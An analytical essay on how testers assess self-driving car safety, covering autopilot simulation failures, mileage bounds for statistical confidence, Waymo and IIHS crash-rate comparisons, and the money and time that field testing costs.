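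Boundary failures are bad for safety, but they are less of a problem for the theory than failures on easier tests. A tester who knows where the boundary lies can look there, while a failure on an easier test can be almost anywhere. For example, at 5 m/s with the arriving car 160 m behind, Apollo changed lanes safely when the car ahead in the new lane was 35 m away. When that car was at any tested distance from 40 m to 160 m, Apollo's software failed during the manoeuvre, mainly because it could not find a feasible way to continue. From 165 m it succeeded again. A tester who relied on rationality would have stopped after the pass at 35 m and missed these failures.

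Apollo's merges from a standstill are nearly as odd. With the arriving car at 85 m it always waited, and at 95 m it merged safely unless the car ahead was right at the merge point. At 90 m the result depended on the car ahead:

| Distance of the car ahead | What Apollo did |
|---|---|
| 5 to 30 m | merged safely |
| 35 to 85 m | waited |
| 90 m or more | pulled out late and hit the side of the arriving car |

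A tester who moved the arriving car in steps of 40 m would have seen Apollo wait at 80 m and merge safely at 120 m, and would have missed the crashes in between. These crashes fall between grid points, like those of the hypothetical car with one extra line of code.

They also raise doubts about how Li and colleagues sort the failures. The eight crashes in 1,001 merge tests match the 0.8% in the table, so Li and colleagues evidently count them as boundary failures. Under the definition of rationality, they are failures on easier tests, since Apollo had already passed with the car ahead at only 5 m. The 2024 results show a similar pattern for two other modular systems. In one set of merges, Autoware succeeded with the car ahead at 15 to 45 m and crashed from 50 m on, and CARLA's driver did much the same in a lane change. Li and colleagues conclude that five of the eight autopilots are not rational.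 On a strict reading, at least seven are not, and the apparent advantage of the modular systems largely disappears.

In two further results, autopilots behaved differently after changes that should not have mattered. Li and colleagues report that autopilots can pass a test and then fail it when the tester rotates the whole arrangement of cars on the map, without changing any relative distance or speed. In the other result, LMDrive merged successfully in front of a car 35 m away. When the testers added a second car behind the first, 45 m from the merge point, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting is safe, but the second car should have made no difference, because a car that merges ahead of the first is also ahead of the second.

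One of the reported irregularities may be due more to the test than to the autopilot. In 12.7% of its merge tests, Apollo waited although it had gone first in a harder one. The detailed results contain about 125 such waits, probably most of them, at a single starting speed of 15 m/s. In the runs at that speed, Apollo stopped at the edge of the main road whether it went first or second. Which car went first depended on the arriving car, which an autopilot also drove. When that car was far away, it had time to move sideways within its lane and pass, but when it was closer, it had to stop, which let Apollo go first. The order of difficulty depends on the other cars following a fixed script, which they did not do here.

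### Starting halfway through a manoeuvre

Determinacy is easiest to check with braking. A car that always brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/2b = 20²/10 = 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. After 17.5 m it has slowed to 15 m/s and has 22.5 m left. A car that starts at 15 m/s also needs 15²/10 = 22.5 m, so the test from 20 m/s covers the test from 15 m/s.

Apollo, by contrast, needs more distance to stop when a test starts at a given speed than when it reaches that speed while already braking. It stops from 20 m/s in 50 m, and has 20.4 m left when it has slowed to 15 m/s. In a fresh test that starts at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 m. A test that starts at that speed 20.4 m from an obstacle will therefore end in a collision, although Apollo passed through the same position and speed safely in the first run. The difference grows at higher speeds. At 27.5 m/s, the stopping distances for a fresh start and for a run already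 braking from 30 m/s differ by 26 m for Apollo and 22.1 m for Autoware. Only LGSVL's braking was determinate, and none of the eight had determinate acceleration.

The lack of determinate acceleration can also cause a crash. In one run, CARLA's autopilot started 11.05 m from an intersection at 5 m/s and crossed safely ahead of an arriving car. After 2.7 m it had reached 6.3 m/s. When the testers started a new run from that position and speed, with the arriving car where it had been at that moment, the autopilot accelerated less and hit the other car.

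An innocent explanation for Apollo's inconsistent braking is that the software raises its deceleration gradually, by at most 4 m/s² per second, so it takes 1.5 seconds to reach its maximum of 6 m/s². A car that is braking hard has already gone through this delay, while a car starting a fresh test at the same position and speed has not. If testers included the current deceleration in the description of the starting state, much of the inconsistency might disappear, but they would have another parameter to vary, and the fresh start would still need its own test.

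### What carries over to cars on the road

All eight systems are research software or simulator components, not commercial robotaxi systems, and some behave unrealistically. CARLA's driver, for example, brakes from 5 m/s at an average of 15.6 m/s², far harder than the grip of ordinary tyres allows. The tests used few starting states, often four per scenario type for the modular systems and two for the learned ones. The comparison between the two groups is also uneven, because Apollo and Autoware received the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, while the learned systems had to work from sensor data. For these reasons, the failure rates cannot be used to estimate how often a commercial fleet would fail.

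The modular results still bear on the assumptions. Apollo and Autoware had correct information about where everyone was, so bad cameras did not cause their failures. Random variation did not cause them either, because Li and colleagues fixed the random settings and changed the scheduling to make the results reproducible. Chance may play a larger part in the learned systems' results, because those systems are less deterministic.

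Ordinary simulated driving might not have exposed these problems. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) also ran the four learned systems on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that scores them on a mix of ordinary and difficult situations. The benchmark was poor at detecting hazards that the targeted tests revealed.

A commercial system might be rational and determinate, but passed tests cannot establish this, just as they cannot establish the uniformity hypothesis. An assessor who wants to skip the easier tests needs a reason based on how the system works.

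### Designing a system that testers can check

This is why Li and colleagues want developers to build in both determinacy and rationality from the start. For determinacy, they propose that the software calculate each step of braking or acceleration from the current state of the car and its surroundings, using the same rule every time. A run that starts halfway through a longer run is then identical to the longer run's second half. They offer no comparable method for rationality. They think it is possible, at least in theory, in a traditional design process, but find it difficult to imagine how anyone could guarantee it for an end-to-end system.

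The results show that a modular design is not enough, since Apollo and Autoware are both modular. Determinate braking does not ensure safety either, since LGSVL had it and still failed 58.1% of the tests at yield signs. Rationality and determinacy make it easier to find out whether a system is safe, but a system with both could still fail its hardest test.

Determinacy also conflicts with remembering road users who are out of sight, as good drivers do. If a cyclist disappears behind a parked van, a car that remembers the cyclist should slow down, but a car whose test starts after that has no reason to. The two cars therefore respond differently from the same position and speed. A tester can count the memory as part of the car's state, but then has to reproduce it, which is hard when a learned system stores it as thousands of unlabelled numbers.

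*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) extends the argument beyond cars. Sifakis wants safety-critical systems to fail no more than about once in 10⁸ hours, or 11,400 years of continuous operation, and holds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. He favours architectures with separate functions for perception, reasoning, decision-making and memory, and sees growing interest in them. In January 2025, he and his co-authors had described the opposite trend in driving, towards end-to-end systems, partly because these cost less to develop. However, developers who choose end-to-end systems have no known way to justify testing only the fifty hardest cases.

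## How many miles replace a missing guarantee

An assessor who can prove nothing about a car can still let it drive in ordinary traffic and count its failures. This doesn't require uniform groups, an order of difficulty or a list of possible programs. The hypothetical car with one extra line of code could drive millions of random miles without revealing its fault, but those miles would put an upper bound on how often traffic is likely to trigger it, which is what matters to people on the road.

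A mile drawn at random from the operational profile ends in failure with some probability p. This holds whether the failures come from one common situation or many rare ones, and whether or not the car would behave the same way if a situation were repeated.

The remaining assumptions are mostly about the miles. The test miles must come from the profile the car will meet in use, p must stay constant, and the outcome of one mile must not depend on another. None of these holds exactly. Ten cars that each drive a mile through the same hailstorm provide less evidence than ten independent miles. Still, an assessor can check where and when a fleet drove, while no one can check the uniformity hypothesis even to that extent.

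### The failure-free bound

The chance that a car drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is at most p, the assessor wants a car with a rate of p or worse to have had a chance of no more than 1 − C of getting through:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The car therefore needs about 3/p miles without a failure for 95% confidence.

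*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. It would need about 422 million miles for 99% confidence and about 64 million for 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components.

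The 95% confidence means that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death. It is not the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Cars safer than human drivers often fail this test. One with half the human death rate would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. With a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74%. If the assessor decides in advance to tolerate one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

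### Measuring a rate and beating human drivers

A regulator may want an estimate of the death rate as well as an upper limit. The estimate's precision depends on the number of deaths, because the uncertainty in a count of x rare events is about √x. Estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would drive 8.8 billion miles before causing that many.

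Showing that a car is better than human drivers is harder still if the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ is the car's true rate, and z₁ and z₂ are constants set by the two risks of error. The first risk is declaring a car better when it isn't, and 5% gives z₁ = 1.645. The second is failing to recognise a better car, and 20% gives z₂ = 0.842. For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, n is 11 billion miles. Leaving out z₂ reduces this to 5 billion, but the study then has only an even chance of recognising the better car.

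| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles (2013) | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row depends heavily on the assumed 20% improvement. For an improvement of 5%, the distance for deaths is 215 billion miles. For a car that halves the death rate, the formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, a rough figure because it rests on only about six deaths. Kalra and Paddock consider even their large figures optimistic. They treat the human rate as exactly known, but drivers leave many crashes unreported, and the rate changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

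### The same problem in aircraft

Aviation engineers had met this problem more than twenty years earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would have to be about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a decent estimate.

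Systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The exception does not cover flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, or a car in traffic.

Cars have an easier target. At RAND's assumed average speed of 25 mph, human drivers cause a death about once in 3.7 million hours, roughly 2,700 times as often as Butler and Finelli's system is allowed to fail. This difference is the only reason a large taxi fleet might be able to drive the required distance. A developer who wants cars to be a hundred times safer than human drivers gives up most of that advantage.

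Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how long a system that has not failed so far will keep going. Suppose an assessor knows nothing in advance and treats all failure rates as equally likely. After n miles without a failure, the probability density of the rate p is ne^(−np), and the chance of m more miles without one is

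∫ ne^(−np) e^(−mp) dp = n / (n + m).

When m = n, this probability is one half, so a fleet that has completed 275 million miles without a death has an even chance of completing another 275 million without one. An assessor who wants to be 99% sure that the next million miles will pass without a death needs the fleet to have already driven 99 million without one. Reaching that confidence with fewer miles requires knowing something about the fleet before the test starts.

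### Starting from other evidence

Developers usually have some evidence of safety, such as simulation results. Many cars also include a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional means. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference to count such evidence.

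Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete probability distribution over failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for only two things. The first is an engineering goal, such as a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers, along with how confident the assessor is, before any road test, that the car meets it. The second is a rate that no car could beat, because tyres burst and engines fail; the paper uses 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. Many distributions fit these statements, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence after the test.

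In a test without deaths, the worst case is that the car either only just meets the goal g or has a death rate just above the human rate p. Each mile without a death slightly raises the odds that the car meets the goal, and after n miles these odds have grown by a factor of about e^((p − g)n).

Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, which must rise by a factor of 2.1. This takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which must rise by a factor of 171, and this takes 476 million miles.

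The saving thus comes almost entirely from the starting confidence. By the same formula, a prior confidence of about 49% requires as many miles as RAND's 275 million, and at 95% the assessor needs no miles at all. So the method is useful only to someone who already thinks the car is about as likely as not to be a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing the prior on how many of the earlier systems that passed similar verification later turned out to be free of safety faults. There is little such history for cars that drive by machine learning, and the 2019 paper concedes that nobody has yet worked out how to support a strong enough prior.

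One death would also eliminate the saving. Starting from the same 90% confidence, the formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles to reach 95%, over three times as many as the ordinary method requires after one death. The worst case now assumes that a good car would be nearly perfect, with a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, so the death is very strong evidence that the car is not good. This is harsh, and it depends on a number that is hard to determine. But a developer who claims credit for prior evidence should expect to lose more when that evidence turns out to be wrong.

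### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so an assessor could count crashes instead and need fewer miles than RAND's billions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has done this for Waymo, the former Google project that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 crashes in 49.96 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

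This is strong evidence that these cars crashed less than human drivers did. The difference is so large that a few million miles would have been enough to detect it. The mix of cities explains little of the difference. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, while Los Angeles and Phoenix each supplied about two fifths of the human miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

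The crash rate does not tell us the rate of fatal crashes, though. Waymo had no fatal crashes in those years, so by the failure-free bound its rate is below 6 per 100 million miles. In the human data, 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles were in a fatal crash. Waymo's rate could therefore be nearly three times the human one.

A car that crashes a third as often as human drivers will cause about a third as many deaths only if its crashes are as deadly as theirs. Suppose a fault makes the car hit and kill a pedestrian once in 20 million miles. This would raise its crash rate from 1.28 to 1.33 per million miles, a change too small to notice, but it would also cause 5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the national rate for human drivers.

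More recent figures narrow this gap. Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The percentages imply about three such crashes instead of 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is still at least 85%. Waymo does the analysis itself but publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat it. The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show that those miles were free of deaths.

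### One average for many conditions

A failure rate from random miles is an average, and it can hide large differences between driving conditions. Suppose a car completes 275 million miles without a death, and 1% of those miles were in snow. The 2.75 million snowy miles alone show only that its death rate in snow is below 109 per 100 million miles, which is a hundred times the human average. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its record provides almost no evidence about driving in snow. Testers can drive more often in rare conditions and correct for it afterwards, which is the idea behind importance sampling.

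The IIHS results differ a good deal from city to city:

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 |

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human one. Teoh and colleagues put the difference at 3%. The IIHS news release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%, which is closer to the difference between the unrounded rates. Neither figure means much, because Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Even if Waymo's cars were exactly as safe in Austin as elsewhere, they would have had a 16% chance of two or more crashes over that distance.

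By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, 38 times as many. It reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, against 3.25 for human drivers. These rates cover only injury crashes, so they don't directly correct the IIHS figure, but they make it hard to believe that Austin is an exception.

Small samples can also mislead in the other direction. For Atlanta, Waymo lists 100% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, because it had none in 8.6 million miles. With no such crashes over that distance, the upper bound on the rate is 0.35 per million miles. The human rate is 0.22, so the Atlanta miles alone don't rule out that Waymo is worse than human drivers.

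In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of crash, since IIHS's own figures show about 76% fewer injury crashes. Much of the rest comes from the human crash rates used for comparison. IIHS uses 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo's rate includes an allowance for unreported crashes, which raises it by nearly half. That allowance explains the whole difference between the two human rates in Phoenix, but in San Francisco Waymo's rate would still be 3.6 times IIHS's without it.

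The likely reason is that IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights the human rate towards the places where its taxis drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Waymo's choice is closer to the operational profile of its cars. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but the size of its advantage in that city depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with.

### What counts as a failure

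The bound works for any kind of event, so the result depends on how the tester defines the event. During the IIHS study period, US rules made operators of driverless cars report even very minor contact, while human drivers usually report only injuries or damage above a threshold, and often not even those. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For the driverless Waymo cars, this reduced 372 reports to 64. With all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate instead of about a third of it.

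Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judgements like these are subjective. They counted every "maybe" as a crash, which works against Waymo, and two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. Waymo avoids such judgements by comparing only crashes with a reported injury or an airbag deployment. Its injury rate of 0.67 per million miles is higher than the 0.28 that IIHS found, partly because Waymo counts any alleged injury.

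The carmaker Tesla has a record of 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident. Dividing 3 by 380,000 gives an upper bound of about 7.9 notable incidents per million miles at 95% confidence. That is almost twice the rate at which the human drivers in the IIHS study had police-reported crashes. If "notable" meant the same as police-reportable, a car that crashed as often as those drivers would have had a 21% chance of the same record. Tesla would need about 740,000 incident-free miles to show that it matched them, and 2.3 million to show that it matched Waymo's rate of 1.28 per million miles.

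But neither IIHS nor Waymo uses "notable" as a category. If it includes the scrapes that IIHS discarded, the record is more impressive, because cars with Waymo's rate of 7.4 reports per million miles would have had only a 6% chance of having none. If it means only serious injuries, the record is almost worthless as evidence, because human drivers in Waymo's cities have about one such crash in five million miles.

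In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that an assessor who tries to use a log with missing detail cautiously can still make a dangerously optimistic claim. They consider a monitor inside the car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene when it should. If the log records only that the monitor was wrong, the assessor has to guess which error occurred.

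### New software and old miles

All these calculations treat the car as fixed, but developers change it while they test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested and that each new version needs some road testing of its own.

This would be difficult even for Waymo. Since the end of 2024, its cars have driven an average of about 12 million miles a month. Suppose each software version lasted two months and collected 25 million miles. With no serious crash in that time, the upper bound on crashes with serious injury or death would be 0.12 per million miles, below the human rate of 0.21. For deaths alone, the bound would be 12 per 100 million miles, eleven times the national human rate. Waymo would replace each version long before anyone could show that its death rate was as low as that of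 human drivers.

Developers could instead try to extrapolate from past improvement with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the intervals between failures as engineers find and repair faults. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six recorded stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

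Zhao and colleagues applied such models to data from Waymo's test cars, which handed control to a human driver 528 times over 51 months. After some correction, most of the models gave fairly similar forecasts for the next handover, about 7,000 to 8,000 miles later. These forecasts are useful for planning tests but not enough for a safety decision, which needs a forecast for the latest version. A bad update can raise the failure rate sharply, and the forecast will not reflect this until the car fails again.

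One way to keep some value in the miles driven before an update is to argue that a separate safety subsystem, which the update does not change, prevents most accidents, so the overall accident rate hardly changes. Zhao and colleagues (2020) call this a first approximation, because a new driving program will create different kinds of dangerous situations, which the subsystem may handle less well.

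The other is to give old miles partial credit. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and now faces summer. Bad conditions make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. The calculation assumes the car itself doesn't change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

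## What field testing costs in money and time

An assessor can convert required miles into calendar time with a simple formula:

years = miles / (vehicles × average speed × hours driven per year).

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 vehicles driving at 25 mph day and night, or 21.9 million miles a year. That fleet would need about 12.6 years to drive 275 million miles, the distance it would have to cover without a death to show that it matches the human death rate. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 402 years. In 2016, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had only 55 test vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles since 2009. At that pace, 275 million miles would have taken over a thousand years.

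Fleets have grown much larger since then. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026. The forecasting site FutureSearch estimates that they drive a combined 6 million miles a week. That is about 190 miles per vehicle per day, or less than eight hours of driving at 25 mph. *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026) says the company reportedly aims to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

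| Fleet | 275 million miles | 8.8 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 vehicles, day and night at 25 mph | 12.6 years | 402 years |
| 4,488 vehicles, day and night at 25 mph | 102 days | 9 years |
| 4,488 vehicles at 6 million miles a week | 46 weeks | 28 years |
| 20,000 vehicles, same mileage per vehicle | 10 weeks | 6 years |

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, questioned the assumption of a fleet of only 100 vehicles. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but nobody builds 100,000 cars just to test them. Fleets of that size, and Waymo's, exist because the cars already carry customers. A regulator who wants the miles driven before the cars carry passengers has to work with a test fleet, so the relevant row of the table is closer to the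 first row.

### The price of a test mile

The table below gives a rough price for one mile. Only two of its inputs are measurements. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses California's data for the third quarter of 2026, in which Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles and had 6 collisions per million miles, counting any contact. The dollar amounts, times and data volumes are round-number assumptions.

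| Component | Assumption | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensors | $150,000, worn out after 300,000 miles | $0.50 |
| Safety driver | $35 an hour at 25 mph | $1.40 |
| Remote staff | 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, five minutes each, $35 an hour | $0.01 |
| Data handling | 1 gigabyte a second, 1% kept for a year at 1 cent per gigabyte a month | $0.17 |
| Analysis of events | 6 contacts per million miles, 40 hours each at $100 an hour | $0.02 |

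The total is $2.11 a mile, or about $580 million for 275 million miles. Some rows are probably too low, because remote staff are also paid while they wait for a call, and engineers study near misses as well as contacts. Keeping all the data instead of 1% would cost $1.44 per mile for every month of storage, so a developer has to discard most of it, and an assessor who needs that data later cannot recover it.

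The table omits insurance because insurers normally base premiums on the crash rate, which is unknown for a new system. Any figure, even an insurer's, would be a guess.

The safety driver accounts for two thirds of the total cost. A thousand miles take 40 hours of a driver's time, while a car without a driver needs less than half an hour of remote help over the same distance, so removing the driver cuts the cost to about $0.71 a mile. Passengers can then pay part of it, although 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in that quarter had no rider aboard. But a developer can remove the driver only after deciding that the car is safe enough without one, which is what the test miles were supposed to establish.

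### Why the bill comes back

Miles driven on old software are weaker evidence about new software, as the calculations for Waymo's releases showed. In *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019) say each build of hardware and software needs billions of varied test miles, and warn that fixing a fault found on the road would mean starting the tests again. A developer that releases software every two months and wants 275 million miles on each version would need about 24,000 vehicles at Waymo's present mileage per car, which is more than Waymo reportedly plans to have at the end of 2027.

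When something changes, operators run a limited test of what changed. In July 2026, Waymo began driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a safety driver aboard (Waymo calls them specialists), although other vehicles already used its sixth-generation driving system. To prepare for Denver's winters, the company made training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York (Quartz, 2026). Money can't speed up winter testing very much, because a team that finds a fault in the last snow of March may have to wait until November to test the repair on a real road, unless it ships the cars to the Southern Hemisphere.

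Problems in one type of situation can force a company to pay again for testing on a whole class of road. After incidents in freeway construction zones in May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused the rides again in all its markets. Its freeway tests continue with specialists behind the wheel, which is the more expensive way to test. Waymo presumably tested its corrections before July, but the results did not carry over to the November closure.

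### Preparing a new city

Waymo follows much the same steps in each city. According to Waymo (2023), specialists first drive a few cars by hand. The cars then drive themselves while the specialists note local peculiarities, and engineers run the software in a virtual copy of the city. According to Waymo (2025), the company also compares the cars' performance with a "proven baseline" from earlier driving, then changes the software where needed.

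San Diego is a well-dated example:

- Early November 2025: test driving began, according to The Robot Report. Waymo had already visited the city earlier that year.
- 8 July 2026: Waymo announced that its cars would soon drive there without a specialist, at first only for employees.
- 1 September 2026: the public service started, as Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, records.
- 14 October 2026: Waymo (2026) opened the service to everyone.

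Ten months passed between the start of test driving and the first public riders, but testing may not have taken up all of that time. SanDiegoVille (2025) noted at the start that the state's utilities commission had to approve the expansion, and the commission did so only in mid-August 2026. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says the company gets from mapping to paid rides within months in some cities, but takes much longer in cities or states without rules for robotaxis. In Dallas and Houston, selected riders could use the service from February 2026, and it opened to everyone about six months later.

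Ten months of preparation cannot measure how safe the cars are in San Diego. Even 50 test cars that each drove 190 miles a day for 300 days would cover only about 2.9 million miles, about one hundredth of the 275 million. The purpose of the preparation is to find local surprises. The rest of the argument that the cars are safe there relies on miles driven in Phoenix and San Francisco, and assumes that those miles are also evidence about San Diego. Waymo says that it finds fewer local peculiarities with every new city. If that is right, later cities should cost less to prepare, but Waymo benefits from the claim.

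### Five developers and a disinfection robot

Few robot makers have a fleet or a routine like this. Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger (2022), in *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, followed a ten-month test campaign at Kelo, a start-up whose robot disinfects rooms with six ultraviolet lamps. The light is harmful to people, so the robot must detect anyone nearby with its cameras and switch the lamps off. Five developers wrote the software, and three of them, one senior and two junior, also did most of the testing. Nobody independent was involved.

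Two or three times a week, one of the junior developers took the robot into a real environment without a formal plan and tried to make it fail. The team often repaired faults on the spot. Once a feature seemed stable, they planned a full week of endurance tests, in which the robot worked for long periods on set routes. The senior developer monitored progress, and hardware engineers helped with faults when necessary.

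The team spent most of its effort testing whether the robot could detect people. It grouped the possible tests by distance, angle, posture and whatever blocked the view, and used a few tests to represent each group, which is the uniformity hypothesis in practice. For each sensor arrangement, the team listed the distances at which it should surely detect a person, those at which it surely would not, and those at which they were unsure. They then concentrated on the unsure distances and their boundaries. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but all the written tests of person detection took place in one room, in natural light, with one person, so none covered the conditions a robot would face when disinfecting a ward at night.

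Paperwork also took a lot of time. Kelo had built a tool to link requirements, risks, faults and test runs, but the developers used it only occasionally because they did not have time to enter every run by hand and maintain the tool. Ortega and colleagues found 238 reported runs between June 2020 and April 2021, and had to set aside about as many log files because they could not link them to any report. Even if all 238 runs had been independent and free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 1.3% per run. The runs helped find faults, including many in the hardware, but there were far too few of them to show that the robot would rarely shine its lamps on a person.

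### When testers cannot reach the real environment

Armed forces normally accept a new system after a sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests. An autonomous system's behaviour depends on how it interprets sensor data, models its surroundings and weighs mission goals. No test programme can cover every context in which it may have to make a decision, yet commanders need to know how it will behave in situations quite unlike the tests.

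Extra test miles help less with military systems than with self-driving taxis. A taxi company can test on the streets where its cars will work, but an air force cannot randomly sample the conditions of a war that has not started, and an enemy will look for situations that the testers missed. *Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Helle, Schamai and Strobel, 2016) cites Werner Dahm, who wrote in 2010, as chief scientist of the US Air Force, that only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified because verification methods were lacking. The paper also reports that verification and validation already accounted for over 25% of total development costs, and that researchers expected the effort to rise disproportionately with autonomy.

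### What a guarantee would save

Some of these costs have causes other than the missing guarantee. Even if somebody proved that a car which passes certain tests drives safely throughout its design domain, the developer would still have to map each city and collect data to train the software. It would also have to find out what the domain contains, because a proof covers only the situations that its assumptions describe. Koopman and colleagues consider this search the main reason for driving test cars on public roads. Their examples of what there is to find include unusual road markings, local driving habits, and map data that look correct but are misleading. They expect the search never to end because the world keeps changing.

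The guarantee would remove the need to drive miles only to lower a statistical bound and to repeat them after each release, and it would save much of the safety drivers' time. Company accounts are unlikely to show this saving separately, since one drive through San Diego can serve mapping, training and testing at once. By a rough comparison from the cost table, 275 million miles cost about $580 million in a dedicated test with safety drivers. If a taxi fleet drives the same miles for its passengers anyway, the only added cost is data handling and analysis, at about $54 million. Most of that saving comes from collecting the evidence after release, when the public already bears the risk.

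### Who can pay

Waymo can pay for extensive road testing. Sherwood News reports that it raised $16 billion in February 2026, which put it far ahead of smaller competitors such as Wayve and Pony AI, and another $5 billion in October. But at $2.11 a mile, a dedicated test of 8.8 billion miles would cost $18.6 billion, more than Waymo raised in February. *Waymo Is Officially Hitting the Highway* reports that even a company as large as General Motors stopped funding its money-losing robotaxi unit, Cruise, in late 2024.

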